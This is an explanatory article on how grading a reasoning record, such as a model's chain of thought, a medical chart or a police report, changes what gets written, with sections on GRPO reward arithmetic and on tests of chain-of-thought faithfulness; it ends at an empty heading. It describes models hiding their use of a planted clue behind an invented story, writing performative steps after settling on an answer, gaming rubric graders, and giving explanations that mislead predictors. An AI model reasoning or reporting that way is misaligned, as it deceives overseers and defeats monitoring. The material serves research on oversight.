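# Grading Written Reasoning: Chains of Thought, Medical Charts and Legal Files

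## What a reasoning record is and what it means to grade one

A reasoning record is a text that purports to show how someone or something reached a decision. One example is the six lines of working a language model writes before its answer to a school arithmetic problem. A second program gives the model one point if the answer matches the key, and a fraction of a point more if the working looks clear and complete. Another example is the note a doctor writes after seeing a patient with chest pain and deciding against admission. The note sets out the symptoms, the examination and the possible diagnoses. A reviewer at the patient's insurer, who has met neither the doctor nor the patient, reads it to decide whether the visit justifies the fee.

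Neither reader saw the decision being made, so each has to judge it from the text. That judgement affects how much the doctor is paid and how the model will write next time. A "grader" here is anyone or anything that scores a record in this way, such as a program used in training, a payer, an auditor or a court. Grading gives the writer a reason to keep a good record, but it may also give the writer a reason to produce a text that reads well and no longer records how the decision was made.

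### How training scores a model's text

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Its chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning it writes before its final answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces the technique to 2022, when researchers noticed that models did better on simple logic and mathematics if the prompt included worked examples or just an instruction to think step by step. Since OpenAI's o1 model of 2024, developers have trained models to write a chain of thought without being told to.

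The usual training method is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, and a grader gives each attempt a number, the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal parameters so that text like the high-scoring attempts becomes more probable and text like the low-scoring ones less so. The cycle repeats over a large set of problems. The reward can have two parts:

reward = outcome reward + *w* × record score

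The outcome reward depends only on the final answer or result, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The record score depends on the reasoning record's content or style, and the weight *w* sets how much this score counts. If *w* is zero, two attempts with the same answer earn the same reward, however different their working. With *w* above zero, the attempt with the higher record score earns more, so training favours whatever the grader scores highly.

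A record score can be very crude. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) trains models with several rewards that concern length. One of them is 1 or 0 for correctness minus α × |*b* − *n*|, where *b* is the target number of tokens given in the prompt, *n* is the number the model writes, and α sets the size of the penalty for writing too much or too little. The length penalty does not depend on what the text means. More elaborate graders use another language model to judge whether the steps are valid or the explanation is complete.

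Training still changes the chain of thought when *w* is zero, because it makes every part of a successful attempt more probable, including the reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes this process as a search for the chains of thought most useful for reaching a rewarded answer. It likens an ungraded chain of thought to a private space where a person can think anything without punishment. The comparison is a reasonable argument against adding a penalty, but a weaker argument that the text will be accurate, since text can be useful without describing anything. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubted reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to write faithful chains of thought at all. The same article cites a 2024 result in which strings of dots worked in place of readable reasoning.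 The chain of thought may therefore already be a poor account of the computation before a record score is applied, and any damage from grading has to be measured against that starting point.

OpenAI has not published the raw chains of thought of its reasoning models since 2024, and Google DeepMind and Anthropic have adopted the same policy, so outsiders mostly read summaries. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking a reader would need to judge confidence, and may add coherence the original lacked.

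### Faithful, performative and monitorable

Many researchers treat a visible chain of thought as an explanation of the model. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that built chain of thought into a model or dataset also presented it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical AI papers, 16 of 42 did so. This view treats several properties as one, although a text can have some of them without the others.

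A record is **faithful** if it reflects what actually produced the decision. For a language model, Li and colleagues set two conditions. The network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) must encode the content of the stated step, and that encoding must help cause the output. Faithfulness is therefore a relation between the text and something outside it, so a reader cannot establish it from the text alone.

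Reasoning text is **performative** if it displays deliberation that did not contribute to the decision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) apply the word to a model that keeps generating text that reads like working-out after it has become strongly confident of its final answer. *Drop the Act* (2026) gives an example from a set of school mathematics problems. The model could already give the correct result when it was cut off partway through and made to answer, but when left to run it wrote six more steps before giving the same result. Those steps may be good mathematics, but they count as performative because the answer no longer depended on them, although the interruption cannot quite rule out that they served as a check. The label does not imply an intention to deceive, and it describes a stretch of text on a particular problem more than it describes a model. Boppana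 and colleagues found much less performative text on graduate-level science questions than on questions that mainly call for recall.

A record is **monitorable** if a reader can use it to detect a given property of the behaviour, even if not every step is faithful. The property might be deception or something innocent, such as reliance on a hint. OpenAI stresses that monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the model, because a better reader can detect more from the same text. As a practical test, Li and colleagues require the monitor to beat a simple baseline on cases it has not seen before.

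An invented example in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, shows how these can differ. A model gets a mathematics problem that is too hard for it, and the prompt contains the clue "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The chain of thought makes no progress on the problem. It then mentions a dream about multiplying 8 by 2 to get 16, returns to the problem for a while, raises the question of what 16 plus 7 is, and ends with the answer 23.

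This is a false account of where the answer came from. There was no dream, and the text omits the step that mattered, reading the clue. But anyone who follows the arithmetic can see that it has nothing to do with the problem and that something else supplied the answer. The chain of thought is therefore unfaithful about the source of the answer but monitorable for the use of a hint. METR says such a text fails "strict" faithfulness, which requires the model to acknowledge the clue, but passes a "relaxed" version, which also accepts a text that shows every major step.

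The pattern also held beyond the toy case, with real models and 131 clues. A detector given the problem, the chain of thought and the answer, but not the clue, caught 99.3% of the attempts that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that did not. All the attempts that used a clue were on problems the models could not solve without one, which probably makes an unexplained right answer easier to spot.

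Graders can also be unreliable when the written reasoning does seem to affect the model's answer. Li and colleagues had a jury of three language models grade other models' analyses of security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the answer and a reference answer, but for one of the models its verdicts matched those of human reviewers in only 42% of cases. Always giving the most common verdict would have matched 53%. In one case the jury accepted a claim of memory overflow that was based on a plain mistake about how standard C functions find the end of a string. Yet when the researchers interfered with the activations associated with identifying a vulnerability, the model's verdicts changed more often than under random interference, which is some evidence that this part of the reasoning affected them. The jury's poor grading therefore doesn't indicate that the text was disconnected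 from the computation.

### Records with several readers

Doctors and lawyers have long written for more than one reader. A lawyer's file has to serve the colleague who takes over the case, the client or insurer who pays the bill, and perhaps a court that later asks what grounds the lawyer had. For the medical chart, *The Multiple Bodies of the Medical Record* (Berg and Bowker, 1996) lists insurers who want to know why a treatment was necessary, researchers who want data on symptoms and results, and governments and hospital boards who want to know how long patients stay and why. An audit committee or a court may also read the chart. A physician writing in The Hospitalist complains that clinical documentation now has "too many masters", and counts compliance, quality review, legal defence, utilisation review and reimbursement among them. The chart's non-clinical uses are old. According to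 Berg and Bowker, the first official efforts to standardise American medical records, early in the twentieth century, arose mainly because nobody had a way to decide which hospitals and doctors to accredit.

The classic study of how such readers affect a record is "Good Organizational Reasons for 'Bad' Clinic Records", a chapter of *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967) by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel, written in collaboration with Egon Bittner. It grew out of research on how an outpatient psychiatric clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles, selected people for treatment. The researchers meant to reconstruct the selection from the clinic's case folders, but the folders often omitted basic facts and often gave no indication of how the clinic had made its choice.

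Garfinkel thought that a better form would have the same gaps, because they followed from the way the clinic worked rather than from careless clerical work. Some of the reasons were ordinary. Every entry took staff time, and the benefit would go to future researchers with questions that nobody had asked yet. Staff were also reporting on their own work, and an entry might one day count against them.

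Garfinkel's main argument is that the clinic's staff kept folders that were closer to the record of a contract between clinic and patient than to the actuarial record a researcher wants. The staff wrote down what they would need if somebody later asked whether the two had dealt with each other properly and whether the clinic had met its responsibilities. A researcher needs the same facts in the same form for every patient, so that cases can go into a table. Terse, ambiguous entries protected the clinic well because a colleague who knew the clinic could fill in the rest and read them to fit whichever question came up. For the same reasons, an outsider trying to count cases could do very little with them.

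This interpretation is based on a single clinic, with no comparison group of staff who expected no scrutiny, so it supports a mechanism but not an estimate of its size. Garfinkel did not accuse the staff of writing falsehoods. Berg and Bowker, who draw on Garfinkel, also say that the tidy account in a chart need not involve lying or a cover-up, because it builds up through small adjustments. On the Dutch wards that Berg observed, junior doctors would ask a nurse what to prescribe while filling in the order form as though the instruction were their own. When a patient had been in hospital for several days, nurses might skip a blood-pressure measurement and enter yesterday's figure in today's column.

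When writers have more at stake, they can adjust the record a great deal. *What is Recorded is Never Simply 'What Happened'* (Trace, 2002) opens with the arrest report on Rodney King, whom Los Angeles police officers beat in 1991. In the report, King recovers from a Taser, resumes a "hostile charge", and receives baton blows to the arms and legs "to incapacitate him", so that every blow appears justified. A bystander's video showed officers repeatedly striking King while he was on the ground. Trace relies on fieldwork by John Van Maanen and Brian Pentland, who concluded that police officers and auditors write their records with outsiders in mind, and that the impression these records make generally matters more to the organisation than their technical use.

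Poor records have often led to demands for more documentation. In a letter to a psychiatry journal, the psychologist Ginsberg cites Garfinkel and calls distortions in records short-sighted adaptations to the conditions of care. Ginsberg wants payers and accrediting bodies to anticipate how their demands for data will affect the people who supply it. Hospitals have created a new occupation to meet these demands. *Good organizational reasons for better medical records* (Pine and Bossen, 2020) is a study of these specialists, whose job is to make clinical documentation more complete and accurate.

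The analogy with language models has a limit. A nurse or a police officer knows who may read the record and can write accordingly before anyone has complained. Reinforcement learning doesn't require this foresight, because the grader scores many attempts and the algorithm strengthens whatever scored higher. Both processes can produce similar text, but a remedy that works by changing what a professional expects may have no equivalent in training.

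### What a record score could change

A record score may change only the wording of a record. The doctor or model then decides as before, for the same reasons, but describes those reasons at a different length or in a different order. The score may also change the link between the wording and the decision, so that the record no longer reflects what produced the decision.

Grading can also strengthen the link between a record and the work it describes. A chart with a space for the patient's temperature every eight hours leads nurses to take it that often, and doctors then act on the readings. Similarly, a grader who insists that a record include a step may get the step carried out, not just written down.

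Lewis-Lim and colleagues report mixed results. They measured faithfulness by how much a chain of thought helps another model predict the first model's answers to related questions. Rewarding the model Qwen3-8B for writing less than in other attempts at the same problem cut its text by 65%, and this measure rose slightly. Olmo3-7B, trained with the length target described above, became less faithful on a task of predicting diabetes from patient records. Before the training, it answered yes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others, and its reasoning gave glucose as the deciding factor. Afterwards, it answered yes in about half of its attempts on prediabetic patients and a quarter of those on patients with normal glucose. Its reasoning still gave raised glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer reliably followed it.

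Those comparisons are with the models before this training, so the changes result from the training as a whole and not necessarily from the length term. Still, in the diabetes case the stated reason stayed in the record while its connection to the answer weakened, so reading the record is not enough to answer the question. Similarly, someone reading a medical chart can't tell yesterday's blood pressure, copied into today's column, from a new measurement.

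## How a score on the record changes what gets written

With λ as the weight in place of *w*, the reward for a single attempt, its outcome reward plus its weighted record score, is

R = R_outcome + λ · R_record

If a correct answer earns 1 and the record score's weight λ is 0.01, a perfect record score of 1 adds only a hundredth of what a correct answer earns. A developer might choose such a small weight hoping that the record score will break ties and otherwise have little effect. Whether this works depends on how the training algorithm uses the resulting reward.

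One of the length rewards that Lewis-Lim and colleagues test gives a correct answer 1 point plus a weighted length adjustment, which ranges from +0.5 for the shortest attempt at the problem to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong answer can lose points for length but cannot gain any for brevity. Another method they test uses no record score. It cuts off every attempt at a fixed number of tokens and marks what remains, so an attempt that runs over the limit usually has no answer to mark. The outcome reward can therefore favor shorter attempts even when λ is zero.

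### When every answer is right

Many developers train reasoning models with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method trains a second model to predict how much reward an attempt should earn, and compares the actual reward with the prediction. GRPO does without the second model. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, has the grader score each one, and converts each reward R_i into an "advantage":

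A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

Here μ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the rewards spread. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so a high record score makes the whole text more probable, including parts that had nothing to do with the score.

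Suppose a model writes four correct answers to one prompt. A grader gives their reasoning style scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the weight on style, λ, is 0.01. The rewards are then 1.002, 1.004, 1.006 and 1.008. Subtracting their average, 1.005, and dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.0022, gives advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. With λ at 1, the rewards would be 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, but the advantages would be the same. λ multiplies both the differences between the rewards and their standard deviation, so it cancels. With λ at zero, all four rewards would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The whole reward signal from this prompt therefore comes from the style scores, even at a weight of 0.01.

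Gwak and Ritter (2026) derive the general result in *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards*. Real implementations add a very small constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not exact. With their constant of one millionth, λ in the example would have to fall to roughly 0.000004 before the advantages halved. The style scores determine which of the four texts gains probability, but Gwak and Ritter warn that advantages do not fix the size of the change to the model, which depends on several other parts of the algorithm.

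The advantages change if one answer is wrong. The table shows them for the same four style scores when all the answers are correct and when answer D, which has the highest style score, is wrong and gets an outcome reward of 0.

| Answer | Style score | All correct, λ = 0.01 or 1 | D wrong, λ = 0.01 | D wrong, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | −1.34 | 0.57 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.45 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
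| C | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.18 |
| D | 0.8 | 1.34 | −1.73 | −1.52 |

With the small weight, correctness now dominates and style barely separates the three right answers. With the large weight, answer A becomes less probable even though it is correct, because its plain style puts it below the group's average. So λ does matter in mixed groups, and a developer who tests only those groups could easily conclude that a weight of 0.01 is harmless. As a model improves, it will get more prompts right on every attempt, so more of the reward signal will probably come from groups where only style varies.

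Without the division by σ, the advantages from style scale with the weight λ again. In the all-correct group, they become −0.003, −0.001, 0.001 and 0.003 when λ is 0.01, and a hundred times larger when λ is 1. In the mixed group with the small weight, the wrong answer gets −0.747, about 250 times the largest advantage in size that style alone produces. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that a variant called Dr. GRPO subtracts the average but doesn't divide by σ. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) instead filters the groups, keeping only those with at least one right and one wrong answer, which would remove the all-correct group in the example.

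The division also magnifies mistakes by the grader. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in a group of two, GRPO keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards. A slight difference in style score between two correct answers then counts as much as a large one, though it may come only from the grader's inconsistency. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things equal, the lower bound on the error in a prompt's update rises as the prompt's rewards vary less. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing the division improved both the quality and the variety of the text when the reward was a learned preference score, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. Style scores from a language model are probably closer to the noisy case.

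A tie-break at full strength can still be useful. Gwak and Ritter trained a small model on 30 competition problems, with λ at 0.1 and one of two record scores computed from the model's own token probabilities. One score favoured confident text, and the other favoured text whose uncertainty varied a lot overall but changed smoothly from one part to the next. Each raised average accuracy by about 2 percentage points over the same training without a record score, on four benchmarks that included the training problems. A separate judge also compared correct solutions. Solutions selected using the confidence score beat random ones by a net 13.2 points, but those selected using the other score lost to random ones by 7.7, so a score can evidently improve answers while favouring reasoning that reads worse.

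### Paying for the part that can be measured

Economists have modeled the same problem in employment. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test results. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the test did not measure.

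In the formal version, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer chooses how much to pay per unit of the measured result. The best rate *p* is

p = (B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r · v · (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and the unmeasured task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how quickly each task becomes more burdensome for the worker as effort on it rises. The denominator lowers the rate when the worker dislikes risk (*r*) and the measurement is noisy (*v*).

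The important term is C₁₂, which is positive if effort on one task makes effort on the other harder and negative if it makes it easier. When C₁₂ is positive, paying for the measured task pulls effort away from the unmeasured one. As a made-up example, suppose B₁, B₂ and C₂₂ all equal 1 and measurement is perfect. The best pay rate for the measured task is then 1 when the tasks are independent, 0.5 when C₁₂ is 0.5, and 1.5 when C₁₂ is −0.5. An employer should therefore pay more than the measured work is worth in itself when that work also makes the unmeasured work easier.

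Their most striking result concerns a homeowner hiring a builder who must divide limited attention between something measurable, such as finishing on time, and something unmeasurable, such as care over detail, without which the job is worthless. The best contract then pays a fixed sum with no bonus, even if the builder does not mind risk. Without a bonus, the builder is content to split a normal day's attention as the homeowner asks, but even a small bonus would lead the builder to spend all of it on finishing on time. The all-correct group in GRPO is similar, in that a small reward determines which option is favored because nothing else separates them. The result assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

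For a reasoning record, the measured task is producing text that scores well, and the unmeasured task is deciding well and recording the decision honestly. Whether the two compete has to be checked case by case. A clinician who spends ten minutes completing a note may have less time for the patient. By contrast, filling in the chart that prompts nurses to take temperatures also supports good decisions. A model under a tight token limit may have to choose between polishing its text and checking its work, while a grader that rewards correct intermediate steps may also improve the final answer.

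Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, which tended to employ their own sales staff where individual sales were hard to measure and to use independent agents otherwise. This fits their theory, but it concerns how firms organise selling and doesn't show how large the distortion is when the measured product is a written explanation.

### People who expect to explain themselves

The economic model covers where workers put their effort, but not what happens to their reasoning. Psychologists have studied that by telling some people that they will have to justify their views and telling others that they won't. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews this work, including whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say they think. That question is very important to anyone who reads records, and the answer depends largely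 on who the audience is and whether the writing comes before or after the decision.

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested both conditions together. It asked 325 people about four disputed policies, including capital punishment and a nuclear freeze. Some participants expected their answers to remain anonymous. Others expected to defend their opinions to another participant, whose views they knew to be liberal, knew to be conservative or did not know. Some wrote down their thoughts before marking a position on a scale, and others wrote them afterwards. Raters scored the thoughts for complexity, from 1 for a single consideration to 7 for many considerations and an account of how they interact.

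Among people who wrote first, those facing an audience with unknown views had begun to anticipate objections, and they averaged 2.05 for complexity, compared with 1.56 for those with no audience. An audience whose views were known had much less effect on complexity (1.66 for a liberal audience and 1.76 for a conservative one), but it shifted people's positions. On a seven-point scale where higher meant more liberal, the average position was 4.80 with no audience, 5.48 with a liberal audience and 4.36 with a conservative one.

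Among people who had already marked their position, accountability lowered complexity instead of raising it. Those who faced an unknown audience averaged 1.39, and those who faced nobody averaged 1.64. People in this group no longer reliably shifted their position towards a known audience, and they spent their effort on reasons why they were right. All of them had known from the start whether they would have to justify themselves, so a late warning doesn't explain the result. Unlike the others, they had committed themselves before they wrote.

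The experiment also bears on whether accountability changed what people thought or only what they said. The instructions promised everyone that the written thoughts would stay confidential, yet accountability changed them. When the researchers controlled for the content of the thoughts, the shift towards a known audience shrank but did not disappear. Both findings suggest that people partly shifted their thinking towards the audience and partly just adjusted what they reported. Complex thoughts are not necessarily correct, though, and even the best group's average was low on the scale.

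Philip Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that, according to the research, most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people answer to an audience they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done. Workplaces seldom meet all these conditions. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to stress information their own constituencies would accept over the most accurate information.

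Other experiments compare process accountability, where people must explain how they reached a judgement, with outcome accountability, where only the result counts. This looks like the choice between scoring a record and scoring an answer, and the laboratory results mostly favour process. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, list studies in which process accountability made people less likely to keep putting money into a failing course of action, better at judging probabilities, and more thorough in searching for information. Outcome accountability did better on some tasks that call for holistic judgement, and sometimes led people to look for methods better than the standard one.

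Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage of process accountability would carry over to real organisations. In most of these experiments, participants judged on process did not know what the evaluators regarded as a good process, so they had to reason in a way that almost anyone could defend. Participants judged on outcomes often did know the standard. The experiments may also have treated the two groups differently, giving one a respectful interview about process and the other sometimes only a cash bonus. In an organisation with a well-known checklist, people may conform to the checklist, including its faults. A payer's documentation rules and a training rubric both seem much closer to such a checklist than to the conditions in these experiments.

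### How models under training differ from people under review

Unlike a person under review, a model in training can adapt to how it is scored without anticipating its reader or wanting to impress, and it may never see the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this happens with a criterion that applies to many prompts, such as "well-organized". Once a model happens on an easy way to satisfy the criterion, like opening with a tidy bulleted summary, every later training step reinforces the habit, whatever the content of the answer.

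Keeping the rubric secret cannot recreate the unknown audience that helped people think, because the model learns the grader's preferences from the scores. It also receives many more scores than any professional does. *DeepSeekMath* drew on about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each, so a single pass would involve about nine million graded answers. A grader whose criteria keep changing may be the closest thing to an unknown audience, and Yang and colleagues report less gaming when they leave out a random part of the rubric at each step.

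A chain of thought can also help a model reach its answer. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), rewards for correctness alone led the model DeepSeek-R1 to develop written reasoning with self-checking and error correction, without being instructed to. Scoring such text can change the decision as well as its description. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found their measure of faithfulness significantly lower in 11 of 15 length-training settings. Most of the drop came from less consistent answers, and much less came from information missing from the text. As in the diabetes case, the length pressure may not be the only cause.

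The outcome reward helps protect steps that the answer depends on, a safeguard with no close equivalent in a medical chart. If a style score favours leaving out such a step, accuracy drops and so does the outcome reward. Performative text, which the answer doesn't depend on, lacks this protection and can change to suit the grader without lowering accuracy. When every answer in a group is right, only differences in the style score determine which responses GRPO reinforces.

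A doctor mostly writes the chart after deciding what to do, so the note can influence later care but not that decision. This makes the doctor closer to the participants who had marked their position before writing, whose reasons became simpler and more one-sided when they expected to defend them. The analogy is limited, because those participants were giving opinions on public policy and had no professional duty to keep an accurate record. A model that keeps writing out deliberation after settling on its answer is in a similar position, but it has no reputation to defend, so any slant in the later text has to come from what training has rewarded.

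## How researchers test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer

Researchers can rerun a language model with one detail changed, which a reader of a medical chart can't do with a consultation. They can also stop the model partway through its chain of thought, rewrite a step, or read the network's activations. Four kinds of test use these methods, and they measure different things. A model can pass one and fail another, so a claim that its reasoning is faithful means little without the name of the test.

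### Reading the answer early

If a model has settled on its answer by the third paragraph of its reasoning, the later paragraphs did not produce that answer. *Reasoning Theater*, published by Boppana and colleagues in March 2026, applies this idea to two large open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The models answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sets. MMLU-Redux mainly tests recall, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics.

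Boppana and colleagues took three readings at successive points in each chain of thought. First, a probe, a small classifier they had trained, predicted the model's eventual answer from its activations. Second, they cut the text off and made the model answer at once. Third, a separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, served as a monitor, reading the text so far and naming the answer reached, if there was one. The probe and the forced answer indicate what the model could already answer, while the monitor indicates how much of this a reader could know. The researchers treat the gap between them as a measure of performative reasoning.

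On the recall questions, the probe and the forced answer were accurate almost from the start, while the monitor lagged behind. On a question about the meaning of the term "New World Order", the probe was over 90% confident of the answer from the first step, but the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. On the graduate-level questions, the accuracy of all three started low and rose gradually.

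The researchers measured this by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rose along the chain. A difference of 0 means that they rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on recall questions and 0.012 on hard ones. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the contrast between easy and hard questions is much weaker in that model. Smaller versions of R1 had a smaller difference on the same recall questions, probably because those questions were harder for them.

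R1 kept 97% of its accuracy on the recall questions when it was stopped as soon as the probe was 95% confident. Boppana and colleagues report that this saved 80% of the tokens in their paper, but 68% in a summary on their company's website. Either figure is good evidence that most of the text on easy questions did little for accuracy. The small loss may be because R1 occasionally corrects a mistake in the remaining text.

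A successful early probe shows that the activations contain enough information to predict the answer, but the model may not be using that information yet. An answer forced before the reasoning is finished may be a guess that happens to match the later conclusion.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, ICML 2026) tested nine open-weight models on seven sets of reasoning problems. At each step of the reasoning, the researchers used the logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to activations from earlier layers to estimate which token the model will produce. They counted the model as committed if the correct answer had a probability above 0.3. A program separately checked whether the answer had appeared in the text yet.

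The two signals agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, but agreement depended far more on the type of problem than on the model. It reached 91.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on a set of logic problems and fell to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-32B on a planning task. Of about 168,000 detected mismatches, 58.0% were classed as "confabulated steps", in which the text continued while the internal reading barely changed.

Steps fall into that category only if the reading is stable, so its stability is not separate evidence that they were idle. The interventions are more convincing. Replacing the text of these steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Accuracy was 7.8 points higher when the chain was cut at one of these steps than when it was cut at a random step.

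The 61.9% figure is best read as a rough measure of timing, because the logit lens tracked the correct answer and not the answer the model was going to give. If a model settles early on a wrong answer and never mentions the right one, both signals stay at "no" throughout and the chain counts as perfectly aligned. The figure can't be converted into a share of reasoning that is false.

### Changing or removing steps

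Another approach is to interfere with the written steps and see whether the answer changes. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, changed the numbers in a step by small random amounts and then had the model answer immediately. They did this once with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and once with the earlier steps also altered, to see whether it could lead to the answer without their support. Their score for a step is

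score = ½ (|effect with earlier steps intact| + |effect with earlier steps altered|)

where each effect is the change in the probability of the model's original answer. As an invented example, suppose that altering a step lowers this probability from 0.95 to 0.93 when the earlier steps are intact, and from 0.40 to 0.10 when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.30, so the score is 0.16. A test of necessity alone would have put the step close to zero.

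On a set of competition mathematics problems, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6 scored close to zero (0.005 or less), as did nearly 60% of those written by Qwen3.6-35B. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. In another model, Nemotron3-Super-120B, they found that deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy, whereas deleting high-scoring steps quickly lowered it.

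A simpler version deletes one sentence at a time. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, define necessity as the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer, and sufficiency as the share of sentences that each lead to the original answer when the model sees only that sentence and the question. This method needs no access to activations, so it also works on commercial models.

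The results of removing single sentences from a model's reasoning are easy to misinterpret. In one experiment, Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of a set of school mathematics problems when told to answer directly and 96% when it wrote out its steps, so the chain as a whole clearly mattered. Yet removing a single sentence changed the answer only about 1% of the time, perhaps because the remaining sentences usually still contained enough of the working.

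This kind of redundancy can explain even very low scores, because two sentences that are each enough on their own to give the answer produce a necessity of zero. Basu and Chakraborty argue otherwise. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 0.1% when judging whether film reviews were positive, and they calculate that redundancy could explain this only if the model had at least 1,000 independent routes to the answer. But their inequality sets a maximum on the number of routes, not a minimum.

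An unchanged answer can also mean that the model noticed the interference and corrected for it. Han, Lee and Do (2026) try to account for this in *RFEval*. They start a model's chain of thought with a plausible but flawed passage that argues for a different answer from the one the model gave before. To pass, the model's reasoning and answer must agree both with and without the passage, unless the text openly explains a change of position. The passage must also change the reasoning's conclusion or the final answer.

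Twelve open-weight models failed on 49.7% of outputs, mainly because their reasoning and answers supported different positions. Failures were most common in mathematics and code. The requirement that the passage change something is debatable. A model that points out the flaw and returns to its original answer fails under the stated definition because it shows no influence, although most readers would probably call that good reasoning.

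### Predicting the model's next answer

A useful explanation should help someone predict what the model will do in a similar case. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a measure called normalised simulatability gain. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used it to measure faithfulness in models trained with length rewards.

The test starts with a model's answer to one question, such as whether a patient has heart disease. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and the answer, and predicts what the first model will say about a patient who differs in one or two features. It predicts once without the first model's reasoning and once with it. If a_no and a_cot are the predictor's accuracy in the two conditions, then

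gain = (a_cot − a_no) / (1 − a_no)

For GPT-5.2, five predictors averaged 72.50% accuracy without the model's explanation and 82.05% with it. The explanations therefore removed about 35% of the predictors' errors, a gain of (0.8205 − 0.7250) / (1 − 0.7250) ≈ 0.347. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate overall.

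Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases, and the gain from the explanations that models give to users ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also tested the raw chains of thought, which were about five times as long and helped the predictors less.

A positive gain does not by itself show that an explanation describes the model's actual process. Mayne and colleagues replaced explanations with ones written by unrelated models that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, so any competent account of why someone might give that answer could provide most of it. The drop appeared in all five model families, which is some evidence that models have information about themselves that outsiders lack.

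Much of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict a changed answer too often. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without an explanation and 18.2% of the time with one. Lewis-Lim and colleagues looked at cases in which the model did change its answer, and found that reading the chain of thought made predictors 2 to 3 points less accurate, even before any length training. The written reasoning may therefore be more useful for predicting that a decision will hold than for finding out what would have reversed it, which auditors often want to know.

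Some explanations are badly misleading. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve into the men. The share of explanations that led all five predictors to the wrong prediction was 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and about 15% for the smallest Qwen model.

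Inconsistent answers to the same question also limit the score, even when the model's explanation is honest. For Qwen3-32B the gain was 35.6%, and a predictor that knew the model's most common answer to every question would have reached only 77.8%. The test also suits some tasks better than others. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped people predict news summaries but left much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

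*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an older paper, may have the most important result for graders. It found no correlation between how plausible an explanation seemed and how well it let people predict the model's behavior. A grader who rewards convincing explanations therefore has no particular reason to expect that they will help people predict the model better.

### Planting a hint

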